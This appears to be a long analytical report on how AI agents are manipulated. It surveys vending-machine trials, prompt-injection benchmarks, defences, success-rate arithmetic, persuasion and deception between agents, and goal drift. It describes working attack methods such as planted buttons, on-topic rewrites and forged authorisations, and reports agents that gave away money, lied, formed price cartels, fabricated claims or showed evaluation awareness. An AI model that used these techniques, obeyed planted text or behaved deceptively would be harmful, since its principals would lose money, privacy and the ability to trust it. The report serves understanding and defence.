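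Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The office trials support this. Claudius made bad deals in response to friendly requests that involved no forgery, and Seymour kept saying yes even though its prompt told it to be ruthless. Petersson hypothesizes that the models are helpful assistants "deep down" and drift back to this when they spend hours talking to each other. But helpfulness doesn't explain well what happened to Freysa, which had turned down 481 attempts, some of them appeals to its better nature, before it called a function that it thought would protect the pot.

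Anthropic and Andon Labs offered a different explanation for what happened in the newsroom. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Claudius's may have filled up with conversation until the agent lost track of its goals and priorities. This fits the slow effect of Long's 140 messages and Petersson's description of the two agents' talks, in which their own messages gradually crowded out everything from outside. But it doesn't explain how Claudius could still recognise the forged minutes late in the trial, after about two weeks of accumulated history. The trial didn't test the same minutes on a freshly started pair of agents, which would have helped settle the matter.

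Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said that the newsroom's model had fewer guardrails than those Anthropic provides to Claude's users. Anthropic also added no new defences against manipulation in its office trials. The Journal's results may therefore overstate how easily people could have misled a commercial product at the time. However, it's unclear how much the missing guardrails would have helped, because such safeguards mostly screen for dangerous or abusive content, which wouldn't include an announcement that crisps are free until further notice.

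The supervisor, Seymour, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says the two shared many of the same deficiencies and blind spots. Shared blind spots would explain a fraud that neither agent noticed, but both noticed the one in the newsroom, so the weakness they shared there was a readiness to give in. A supervisor built on another company's model might have been more stubborn, but it would still have depended on Claudius for much of its information and could still have changed its mind.

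In one of Andon's incidents, pranksters created a Slack profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only each user's name, so even a very suspicious agent would have struggled to tell the two accounts apart. No order went through, because a human still had to complete each purchase. The Freysa game had no human between the agent and the payout, so the one successful manipulation lost the whole pot.

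### Newer models and a forged letter

Freysa and the newsroom machine are good evidence that an agent can give away money despite a rule against doing so, and that a supervising agent can accept a fraud it has already identified. A single case is enough to establish each of these. Neither trial can show how often such attacks work, because measuring that takes repeated tests under fixed conditions. The participants were also unusually motivated, and Andon Labs acknowledges that relying on people who try to trick its agents every day sacrifices some realism. But the people in the newsroom could win only snacks and a games console, and a thief with more to gain might work harder.

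Backlund said in the podcast that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, and that Seymour now spent its time on new projects instead of policing discounts. Some of the earlier improvement at Anthropic came about because the staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Judging an agent by how rarely it gives way therefore requires knowing how hard people are still trying to persuade it.

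Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year, provides a steadier comparison. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The best models use their tools at a consistent rate throughout and show no sign of getting worse, so a full context window is a less convincing explanation for an agent's failures than it was in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat the agent with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, so the top models must cope with some deception. But these suppliers lie about goods and prices, and don't forge board minutes or tell the agent that its owner has stopped caring about money.

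Excessive kindness may no longer be the main worry. Petersson and Backlund described Claude models that lied, avoided paying refunds and formed price cartels in a competitive version of the simulation. An agent like that might be harder to talk into a giveaway. But it would be a worse agent for any principal who wanted an honest business, and its behaviour doesn't show that it would recognise an order falsely attributed to its owner.

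The closest repeat of the newsroom trial came in 2026, when about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon agent tasked with buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor then used Claude to fake a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and included an instruction to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

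Vendo did less well at its actual job. While handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Its rejection of the forged letter is encouraging but hard to interpret. If the letter was meant to support a request Vendo had already refused, Vendo may have been refusing the goods again without judging whether the letter was genuine. A better test would have been a forged letter asking for something Vendo would otherwise have bought, such as two hundred extra sandwiches.

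## How often do planted instructions work, and how far has training reduced it?

The success of planted instructions is easier to measure than that of the persuasion in the Freysa game or the newsroom trial, because a researcher can show many agents the same text and count how many obey. Published success rates range from zero to nearly 80%, sometimes for the same model. The rate depends heavily on where the agent encounters the text, how the attacker words it and how many attempts the attacker gets.

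### Clicks on cloned websites

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. They gave the agents 18 ordinary tasks, three per site, such as looking up the details of a calendar event. They placed attacks where an outsider could write on the real site, for example in the location field of an event or in a LinkedIn post. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to a site the attacker controlled.

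Each attack combined a principle of persuasion that works on people, such as an appeal to authority or to what everyone else is doing, with a technique that works on language models, such as supplying ready-made steps of reasoning for the model to continue. Seven principles and five techniques made 35 attacks, and pairing each with all 18 jobs gave 630 combinations per model. Over 3,780 runs, the agents clicked 948 times, an average attack success rate of 25%.

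| Model | Jobs finished when nobody attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Llama 4 Maverick has the second-lowest attack success rate, but it could finish only 22% of the jobs even without an attack. An agent that gets lost early in a job will also fail to act on a planted instruction, so Maverick's low rate is poor evidence of resistance. The rate also leaves out some of the harm, such as the 639 runs in which the agent read the planted text and then looped until it ran out of steps.

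Every principle and technique appeared equally often, so the counts convert directly into rates. Appeals to what others were doing worked in 32% of runs, compared with 31% for appeals to consistency with an earlier commitment and 24% for appeals to authority. Among the techniques, bluntly telling the model to ignore its instructions worked in 15% of runs, half the rate for ready-made reasoning.

The form of the planted control made a larger difference than the wording. Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes and links for 213. The benchmark used buttons for some jobs and links for others, so some of that gap could come from the jobs. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran 35 matched pairs of attacks on a single email job. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% of cases and the link in 9%, while GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each clicked the button in 46% and the link in 6%. The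 test doesn't establish the cause, but one plausible explanation is that an agent normally has to press buttons to do its work, and a planted one looks like part of the site.

Planted instructions also worked more often when they appeared where the agent expected to find its answer. On the LinkedIn copy, the agents had to find out whether a job candidate could work in the European Union. Across the three open-source models, an attack in a random post worked 4% of the time, while one in the candidate's "About" section worked 52% of the time. The rate rose to 59% when the user told the agent to look in that section. Sehwag and colleagues saw something similar with agents that asked for a missing detail and then trusted the reply.

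An attacker who can guess the agent's job can refer to it in the planted instruction. For two jobs, Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the attack's wording to do this, for instance by promising access to the meeting details instead of "the content". Across all six models, clicks on the calendar job rose from 7 to 39 in 210 runs, and clicks on a food-delivery job rose from 14 to 35. Both jobs started far below the benchmark's average, which left plenty of room for an increase. The effect also varied by model and job. DeepSeek-R1 went from 9% to 43% on the calendar job but fell slightly on the food-delivery job, while GPT-5 went from one click to two on the calendar job and stayed at none on the food-delivery job. Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

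They also tested whether attacks that worked on one model worked on others. Of the 80 attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, 89% also succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's worked on GPT-5. Much of this gap arises because both percentages describe the same 71 or so attacks, out of 80 for GPT-5 and 273 for DeepSeek-R1. But the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, and an attacker who finds an attack that works on the most resistant model can still expect it to work on weaker ones.

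Counting a single click has the drawback that an agent might leave the attacker's site at once and do no harm. Korgul and colleagues reply that the attacker writes everything the agent reads after the click, so the principal loses control at that point. They cite a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web agent, in which text planted on the coding site GitHub sent the agent to a page that collected the user's private data. TRAP's age is a more serious limit. The newest model it tested came out in August 2025, so it is a better guide to what makes an attack work than to how often attacks work today.

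### Instructions that alter the user's own task

A planted instruction can give the agent something extra to do, or it can change how the agent does what its principal asked. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists this difference as one of nine ways in which prompt injections vary. If the traveller's agent is looking for a hotel, an instruction to forward the traveller's contacts is off-topic, and an instruction to book the most expensive suite is on-topic. The paper defines topics narrowly, so an instruction to book a flight would also be off-topic.

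They separately record whether an attack changes which actions the agent takes or only the details of those actions. Forwarding contacts requires an extra action, whereas booking the suite only changes the room in the booking the traveller asked for. A safeguard that checks only which actions the agent takes would miss this change.

Chang and colleagues took all 40 user tasks from the office section of AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection, and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, completed every task, and none of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite the cases so that each attack was on-topic, changed only the content of an action, and took effect only if a stated condition held, such as the user asking for a particular thing. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded against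 Luna.

With only 40 cases, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 32%. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases, which makes the starting point of zero less impressive. They also changed three properties at once, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from staying on topic. However, Terra had no feedback from Luna, and Chang and colleagues accepted each rewrite that had the requested properties, whether or not it worked on Luna. An attacker who kept only the attacks that worked would succeed more often.

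Fine-tuning an open model, SecAlign-70B, to resist planted instructions didn't close the gap. Attacks on it also succeeded in none of the original cases and 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Some defences outside the model stopped more attacks, but the agent often completed fewer of the users' tasks. With CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, one attack in 40 succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspected instructions, let through three attacks and preserved 90% of the tasks. A small detection model also let through three but preserved only 40%. MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, let through eight, one more than Luna alone, a difference too small to mean anything.

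Popular benchmarks contain few rewritten attacks. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most of the attacks were visible, came in one piece and applied unconditionally. LLMail-Inject, which came from a public contest, has 208,095 attack texts but only four scenarios. Across all nine benchmarks, 19 of the 144 possible pairings of properties never occurred. A developer can therefore report success against many thousands of attacks without having tested whether an outsider can change the amount on an invoice.

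Demonstrations have shown that on-topic attacks work on deployed products. In one of six public cases that Chang and colleagues describe, a user asks a coding agent to deal with a problem report on a public GitHub project. The agent does so, but also copies information from the user's private projects into the public one. In another, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a document about Albert Einstein correctly and asks whether the summary helped. When the user answers, the assistant stores a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it influences later conversations that include the user's secrets. This second attack is off-topic, but both attacks leave the requested work intact, so a user who checks only whether the job got done would notice neither. These demonstrations show what the products allowed, but not how often criminals do the same.

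### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The oldest form of training against such attacks teaches the model to rank the sources of its instructions. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's system prompt outranks the user's request, and the user's request outranks anything that arrives through a tool or a web page. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that taught it to follow lower-level text that agreed with a higher level and to disregard lower-level text that conflicted with one.

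OpenAI has since built the idea into its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Web pages, attached files and tool results have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A principal can delegate authority, for example by telling the agent to follow the steps in a particular file. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes much the same position by listing Claude's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Other people, other AI agents, documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but does not have to follow them.

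This rule gives the right answer for the hidden line about the most expensive suite, because the line came from a hotel's page and is only evidence of what the hotel wants. The rule is harder to apply to the on-topic attacks, because a hotel's page contains legitimate guidance on how to book, which dates are free and what to do about late arrival. The agent has to follow some of this guidance to do its job. A ranking also does not help with text that contains no instruction, such as a false notice that the conference has moved.

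A written rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it under pressure, so developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack a model during training and reward it for resisting. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

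OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes the aim as resisting malicious instructions while still being able to complete legitimate tasks. The second part is essential because a model that ignored every web page would avoid the malicious instructions on them but couldn't do tasks like booking a hotel.

### Results for recent models

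OpenAI uses GPT-Red for testing as well as training. With GPT-6 Astra, resistance to its indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of the old rate. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

These figures probably overstate the model's resistance, because the attacks come from the same system that helped to train it. An outside test also found a large improvement, but a smaller one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, supplied 1,810 attacks from its 2026 public contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. It estimated how often at least one attack would succeed if the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. The rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra's rate was therefore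 about a third of Sol's, compared with an eighteenth in OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI also built a test around a simulated message board. An agent with a browsing task could come across posts that encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often the older model followed such instructions in ordinary use.

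Models in the same family can differ in how well they resist planted instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, nearly 14 times the rate for the related GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored 99.99% on direct attacks, so a company that compared only those scores would miss the difference that matters for an agent reading strangers' web pages.

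The evidence for Anthropic's models conflicts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that it achieved the best result of any model to that point on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Claude Fable 5, released alongside it in June 2026, is the same model with stricter safeguards. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), attackers who adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic had reported this inconspicuously under a reassuring headline.

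Both accounts could be right. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as roughly as vulnerable to attacks on agents as its two predecessors, and a model can improve at coding while getting worse elsewhere. So one good benchmark result isn't enough to show whether a release is safer than the last.

A later release date doesn't guarantee robustness either. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's admission that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped during the development of the GPT-6.2 models, which led it to adjust how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The slip shows that robustness can be lost between versions, though it doesn't prove that planted instructions became more effective, because those come from outsiders and jailbreaks come from the user.

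### How a small rate adds up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

By the same calculation, the 3.77% success rate that OpenAI measured before GPT-6 Astra would give an attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance would be about 19%, and the attacker would need roughly 330 attempts to raise it above 50%.

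Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off, as figures for an earlier model show. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 95% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and would almost certainly have succeeded within 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This would be expected if attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost never in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

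So the formula tends to overestimate what an attacker gains by repeating similar attacks on one well-defended target. It can also underestimate the gain, because an attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the next attempt.

This matters less to an attacker who plants text on a public page. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.21% of them obey it, the attacker can expect 21 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. For a single traveller, the risk on one booking would be far lower than the published rates suggest, because those rates assume that an attack is present, and most hotel pages don't contain one. A principal's risk is the attack success rate multiplied by how often the agent meets an attack, and the benchmarks measure only the success rate.

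### When the attacker adapts

Most reported scores measure a defence against attacks written by people who had not yet seen it. Real attackers can study a published defence, test against their own copy of the model and revise their attacks until one works. Defences generally score worse, often much worse, when researchers allow this. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The rewritten AgentDojo cases raised the success rate against one model from zero to 17.5%, with far less effort than such an attacker could make.

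Adversarial training is a response to adaptive attackers, since GPT-Red keeps searching for attacks that still work. It is more convincing than training on a fixed list of attacks, and the outside contests suggest that some of the benefit carries over to attacks that people invent. But an automated attacker can only prepare a model for the kinds of attack it discovers. Tests also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

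Very low rates may also understate the risk, because a model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the limits on its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it. OpenAI doesn't connect evaluation awareness to its injection scores. But planted instructions in a test can look artificial, and a model that is more careful when it suspects a test would be easier to mislead on an ordinary hotel page than its published rate implies.

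## Can an agent's goal be shifted without giving it any instruction?

Even if the traveller's agent refuses every order from strangers, it still has to rely on what others tell it about the price of a room, the hotel's address and the date of the conference. A filter that searches for commands can miss false facts, one-sided reviews and a sales agent's argument for a better room.

### Attacks by content

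Schlichtkrull (2025) named this kind of attack in *Attacks by Content* and argued that defences against prompt injection can't stop it. The paper compares two messages from a website selling airline tickets for £100. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, an instruction a well-trained model should disregard. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is true, this is probably the best offer available and the agent should take it, but if it is false, the agent loses its principal's money while doing its job properly. The wording is the same whether the promise is true or false, so reading the message more carefully won't help.

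Schlichtkrull proposes having agents check what they read, rather than making them harder to persuade. They would use methods from automated fact-checking, a research field that tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers in software. The agent would pick out the claims worth checking, look for evidence elsewhere, investigate the source, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to its user. The traveller's agent might check the organiser's site before acting on a notice that the conference had moved, but wouldn't verify the breakfast hours.

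To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document. The model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. Claude Sonnet 4 did best but still included 61.7%, while the worst models included 98.3%. The models almost always included documents for fake charities. A sentence refuting the document cut GPT-4.1's rate from 90% to 45%, and adding a critical note about the source cut it to 6.7%. With both, all but one of the models included 10% or less.

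The test gave the models these refutations, so it shows that they can use a good check, which is easier than producing one. Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems get only 60–65% of real-world claims right, and that attackers can plant false evidence where a checker will look. All 60 documents in the test were misleading, so a model that rejected every document that came with a warning would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't show how many honest documents such a model would reject.

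Checking also takes time and needs a record to check against. After a disaster, people want to donate before reliable information about new charities exists, which may be why fake charities are so hard to catch. A hotel that opened last month also has little record to check, even if everything on its page is true.

### When a false fact changes the goal

A false notice that a conference has moved can make an agent look for a hotel in the wrong district, but it doesn't change the agent's goal, and a corrected address fixes the error. The goal does change if a hotel's sales agent mentions that this traveller's employer always puts speakers in suites and the traveller's agent saves this as a preference, because the agent is now wrong about what the traveller wants. This error is harder to catch. Anyone with a map can see that a hotel is far from the venue, but a check that compares the booking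 with the saved preferences will find nothing wrong with a suite. The error also lasts longer, since a false preference can affect every later booking and not just one trip.

Some claims fall in between. If a page falsely states that the venue admits only guests of its partner hotels, it describes the venue but also gives the agent a new requirement. The agent may keep looking for partner hotels long after it has lost track of why.

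Most experiments can't distinguish these cases because they record what an agent bought, approved or disclosed, and a wrong purchase can come from a changed goal, a false belief about the means, bad bargaining or a simple mistake.

### Bad deals that nobody had to engineer

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another over the prices of real cars, electronics and homes. The seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to pay as little as possible and a budget that ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The two had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

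Some buyers were worse at bargaining. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they examined. Against DeepSeek-R1, a strong seller, three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it was also the buyer. These buyers were still trying to get the lowest price, so their goal hadn't changed.

Other losses were plain errors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, agreed to a price above its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the nine models stayed below 3%. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. Some buyers kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the rounds ran out.

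The overpayments came closer to manipulation. Several models with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, which they could see. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its offers on that figure. The seller didn't have to lie or give an order for the buyer to start treating the principal's spending limit as a reasonable amount to spend.

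The seller's question is only part of the explanation. Buyers with larger budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a valid deal without a discount.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found an even larger weakness that involves no persuasion. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents ordered meals or building work from agents representing businesses. Every model chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a hotel could win bookings by answering quickly. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4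 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

An experiment on manipulation needs a comparison in which the other side is honest. Otherwise, researchers will count mistakes the agent makes from ordinary haste and confusion as successful attacks.

### Sellers that mislead

Bansal and colleagues included such a comparison. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others added fake awards, invented reviews or alarming claims about their competitors. Two further versions contained planted instructions. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the business using each tactic.

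Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, although payments under Gemini rose to 1.6 when restaurants used the stronger planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and restaurants that planted instructions often received every payment. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two small models.

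These results look much better than Schlichtkrull's, where even the best model relayed most of the misleading documents. The difference in tasks may explain this. The assistants in the market had to find particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price, and a fake award has no bearing on whether a restaurant has parking. Schlichtkrull's models had only the document to go on. False claims about what a customer asked for, such as parking, would have been a harder test of the market's assistants. The comparison between instructions and falsehoods is also imperfect, because the stronger planted instructions included false reports that the authorities had closed or were investigating rival restaurants.

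Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2026), in *CONVERSE*, fitted their attacks more closely to what the user wanted. They gave a personal assistant access to an invented user's emails, calendar and accounts, and had it plan a trip, a home purchase or insurance cover with a service provider's agent. They wrote 864 attacks across 12 users, 611 designed to extract private information and 253 to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, mostly by selling the user more than they needed.

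The provider's agent helped with the real task throughout and usually waited two or three turns before introducing the attack. In one case, a home buyer wants to schedule viewings around important personal appointments. The provider's agent suggests cancelling a fertility consultation and a marriage counselling session, arguing that house-hunting is stressful. This is a request, so ConVerse does involve some instruction. But the request depends on a claim about what would be good for the user, so an assistant designed to help the user has some reason to consider it.

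In the travel tasks, the attacks on the user's wishes succeeded 55.3% of the time against GPT-5, 32.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 4.4% against Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the lowest rate, 2.2%, but it completed only 64% of the required parts of the plan, so some attacks may have failed because it didn't get far enough in the task. Sonnet 4 completed 94%, which shows that an assistant can resist most of these attacks and still do the work.

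Vague requests again made attacks easier. The insurance tasks included open-ended requests, such as reducing spending while keeping the benefits. Attacks that tried to cancel existing plans succeeded against GPT-5 82% of the time in the insurance tasks, compared with 58% in the travel tasks.

GPT-5 also gave up private information in 88.5% of the travel attacks that sought it. A leak doesn't itself change the assistant's goal, but someone can use the leaked information to change it later, as happened with the buyers who revealed their budgets.

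Good advice can be hard to distinguish from upselling. In one attack, the provider's agent recommends a home at the top of the user's budget, a property-management plan and luxury travel services, claiming that they all suit a technology professional. The home might be a reasonable suggestion, but the travel services have nothing to do with the request. Gomaa and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the final plan met the attacker's objective, and didn't assess whether the user might have been pleased. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking the provider's claims, so they couldn't use the remedy that Schlichtkrull recommends.

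### Persuasion, deception and threats

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tried to separate the ways one agent can influence another. They define persuasion as offering information, arguments or framings that the other agent takes into its own reasoning, deception as introducing false beliefs, and coercion as threatening or imposing negative consequences. They instructed one agent to use a particular method and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

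In three of the five settings, the target agent had to approve or reject a proposal under written rules on data protection, code security or research methods. Every proposal contained grounds for rejection. In a fourth setting, two agents, each acting for a different user, arranged a meeting. The targets in these four settings were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Rise in approvals by reviewers | Meetings at the influencing agent's preferred time | Negotiations with no meeting agreed |
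|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

When the influencing agent negotiated fairly, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Deception worked best in both kinds of task. Persuasion and coercion got the agent its preferred time more often than fair negotiation did, but many of those negotiations ended without an agreement. Under persuasion, this usually happened because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the pressure and offered a compromise, which the influencing agent rejected, leaving Sonnet's user without a meeting.

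Although the prompt forbade fabrication, 57% of the persuasion runs in the review tasks contained a false claim, and those runs produced 62% of the approvals. When Smith and colleagues kept only runs that followed the instructions, the rise in approvals was still 17.7 points, so argument without detected lies seems to work too. That estimate is less reliable, because the runs left after filtering may differ from the comparison runs in other ways. All the increases in approvals are also somewhat inflated, because the influencing agent could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

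Reviewers recognised threats much more readily than lies. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it did not affect their decision. When they approved a proposal after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. So an agent that resists obvious pressure may still be easy to deceive.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from code-review approvals that involved no provable falsehood. Most of these relied partly on the influencing agent's claims about how the software would run, such as which traffic could reach it. The agent had no way of knowing whether these claims were true, but the reviewer repeated them as facts. The researchers didn't score the claims as false because nothing in the files contradicted them. A hotel's sales agent could do the same by telling the traveller's agent that the conference will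 certainly finish after the last train.

In the review tasks, the target's goal probably stayed the same. The reviewer was still trying to apply the rules, but false premises made a bad proposal look acceptable. The fifth setting comes closer to a change of goal. Two agents worked on the same research problem and shared a forum, and one had a hidden objective of steering the other towards an unproductive line of work. This raised the share of runs in which the second agent substantially changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect varied widely, with clear increases in 12 of 23 pairings. A language model judged how far each agent's research had moved, which is less definite than recording whether a proposal was approved. Still, the second agent ended up pursuing a different project, rather than just accepting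 a false fact about its original one.

### Arguments about something else

Persuasion might also affect an agent's work when the argument is unrelated to the task. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their view on a subject such as university tenure or the colonisation of Mars, then gave them a one-sentence argument for the opposite view. The agents said whether they agreed, restated the position and described how they would apply it. They then did an unrelated web research or coding task.

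The first version of the paper, from February 2026, mainly compared agents that had changed their minds with agents that hadn't, and found small, inconsistent differences. Its main positive result came from a separate experiment that assigned agents a belief at the start of the task. These agents made 26.9% fewer searches and visited 16.9% fewer pages than agents told to stay neutral. However, the prompt also told them to act consistently with the belief, so this effect involved an instruction.

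The October version uses a different comparison. Any conversation may change how an agent works, simply because it leaves more text in the agent's context, so Jeong and colleagues gave some agents a neutral conversation of matching length. In the web research, agents that had received the persuasive argument worked 56% longer than those given the neutral conversation and visited 16% more sites.

A further group, which had no conversation beforehand, makes that result look less impressive.

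| Before the web research | Average time | Average number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 2.47 |
| Neutral conversation | 61 seconds | 2.08 |
| Persuasive conversation | 96 seconds | 2.42 |

The neutral conversation cut the working time by about a quarter. Agents given the persuasive argument were closer to agents that had no conversation, and visited almost the same number of sites. Much of the 56% gap therefore comes from the effect of the neutral conversation. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier conversation itself changes behaviour. They keep the neutral conversation as their main comparison because they want to know whether persuasion affects agents differently from other talk.

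An agent's goal can apparently be shifted without an instruction, but a change of belief doesn't seem to be the cause. Agents that adopted the new view spent an average of 95 seconds on the research, and those that rejected it spent 98. Both groups also visited nearly the same number of pages. If the new belief were affecting the work, the two groups should have differed more.

In the October version, another language model also rated the finished reports on a five-point scale. Agents that had changed their minds scored 0.2 points lower than agents with no earlier conversation, and those that hadn't changed their minds scored 0.1 points lower. These differences are small, and the web-research figures come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that was already old by October. The experiment is fair evidence that unrelated talk can change how thoroughly such an agent works, but it is no evidence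 of a changed goal, since the agents were still researching the topic they had been set.

### Drifting away from the goal

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task. It can happen without a false claim or an outsider's involvement. Arike and colleagues showed in 2025 that agents could drift over long contexts under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation, where they had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. These models were good at keeping to the goal under pressure, but when they took over the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift.

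One explanation is that an agent treats the record of earlier work as evidence of what the work is for. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent prone to drift may mistake an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, for its main one. The false rule about partner hotels could have this effect. Suppose the traveller uses a cheap model to collect options and a better one to make the booking. If the cheap model accepts the hotel page's claim that only partner hotels will do, the better model may inherit a shortlist and notes that make finding a partner hotel look like the task. The better model never sees the original claim, which it might have rejected.

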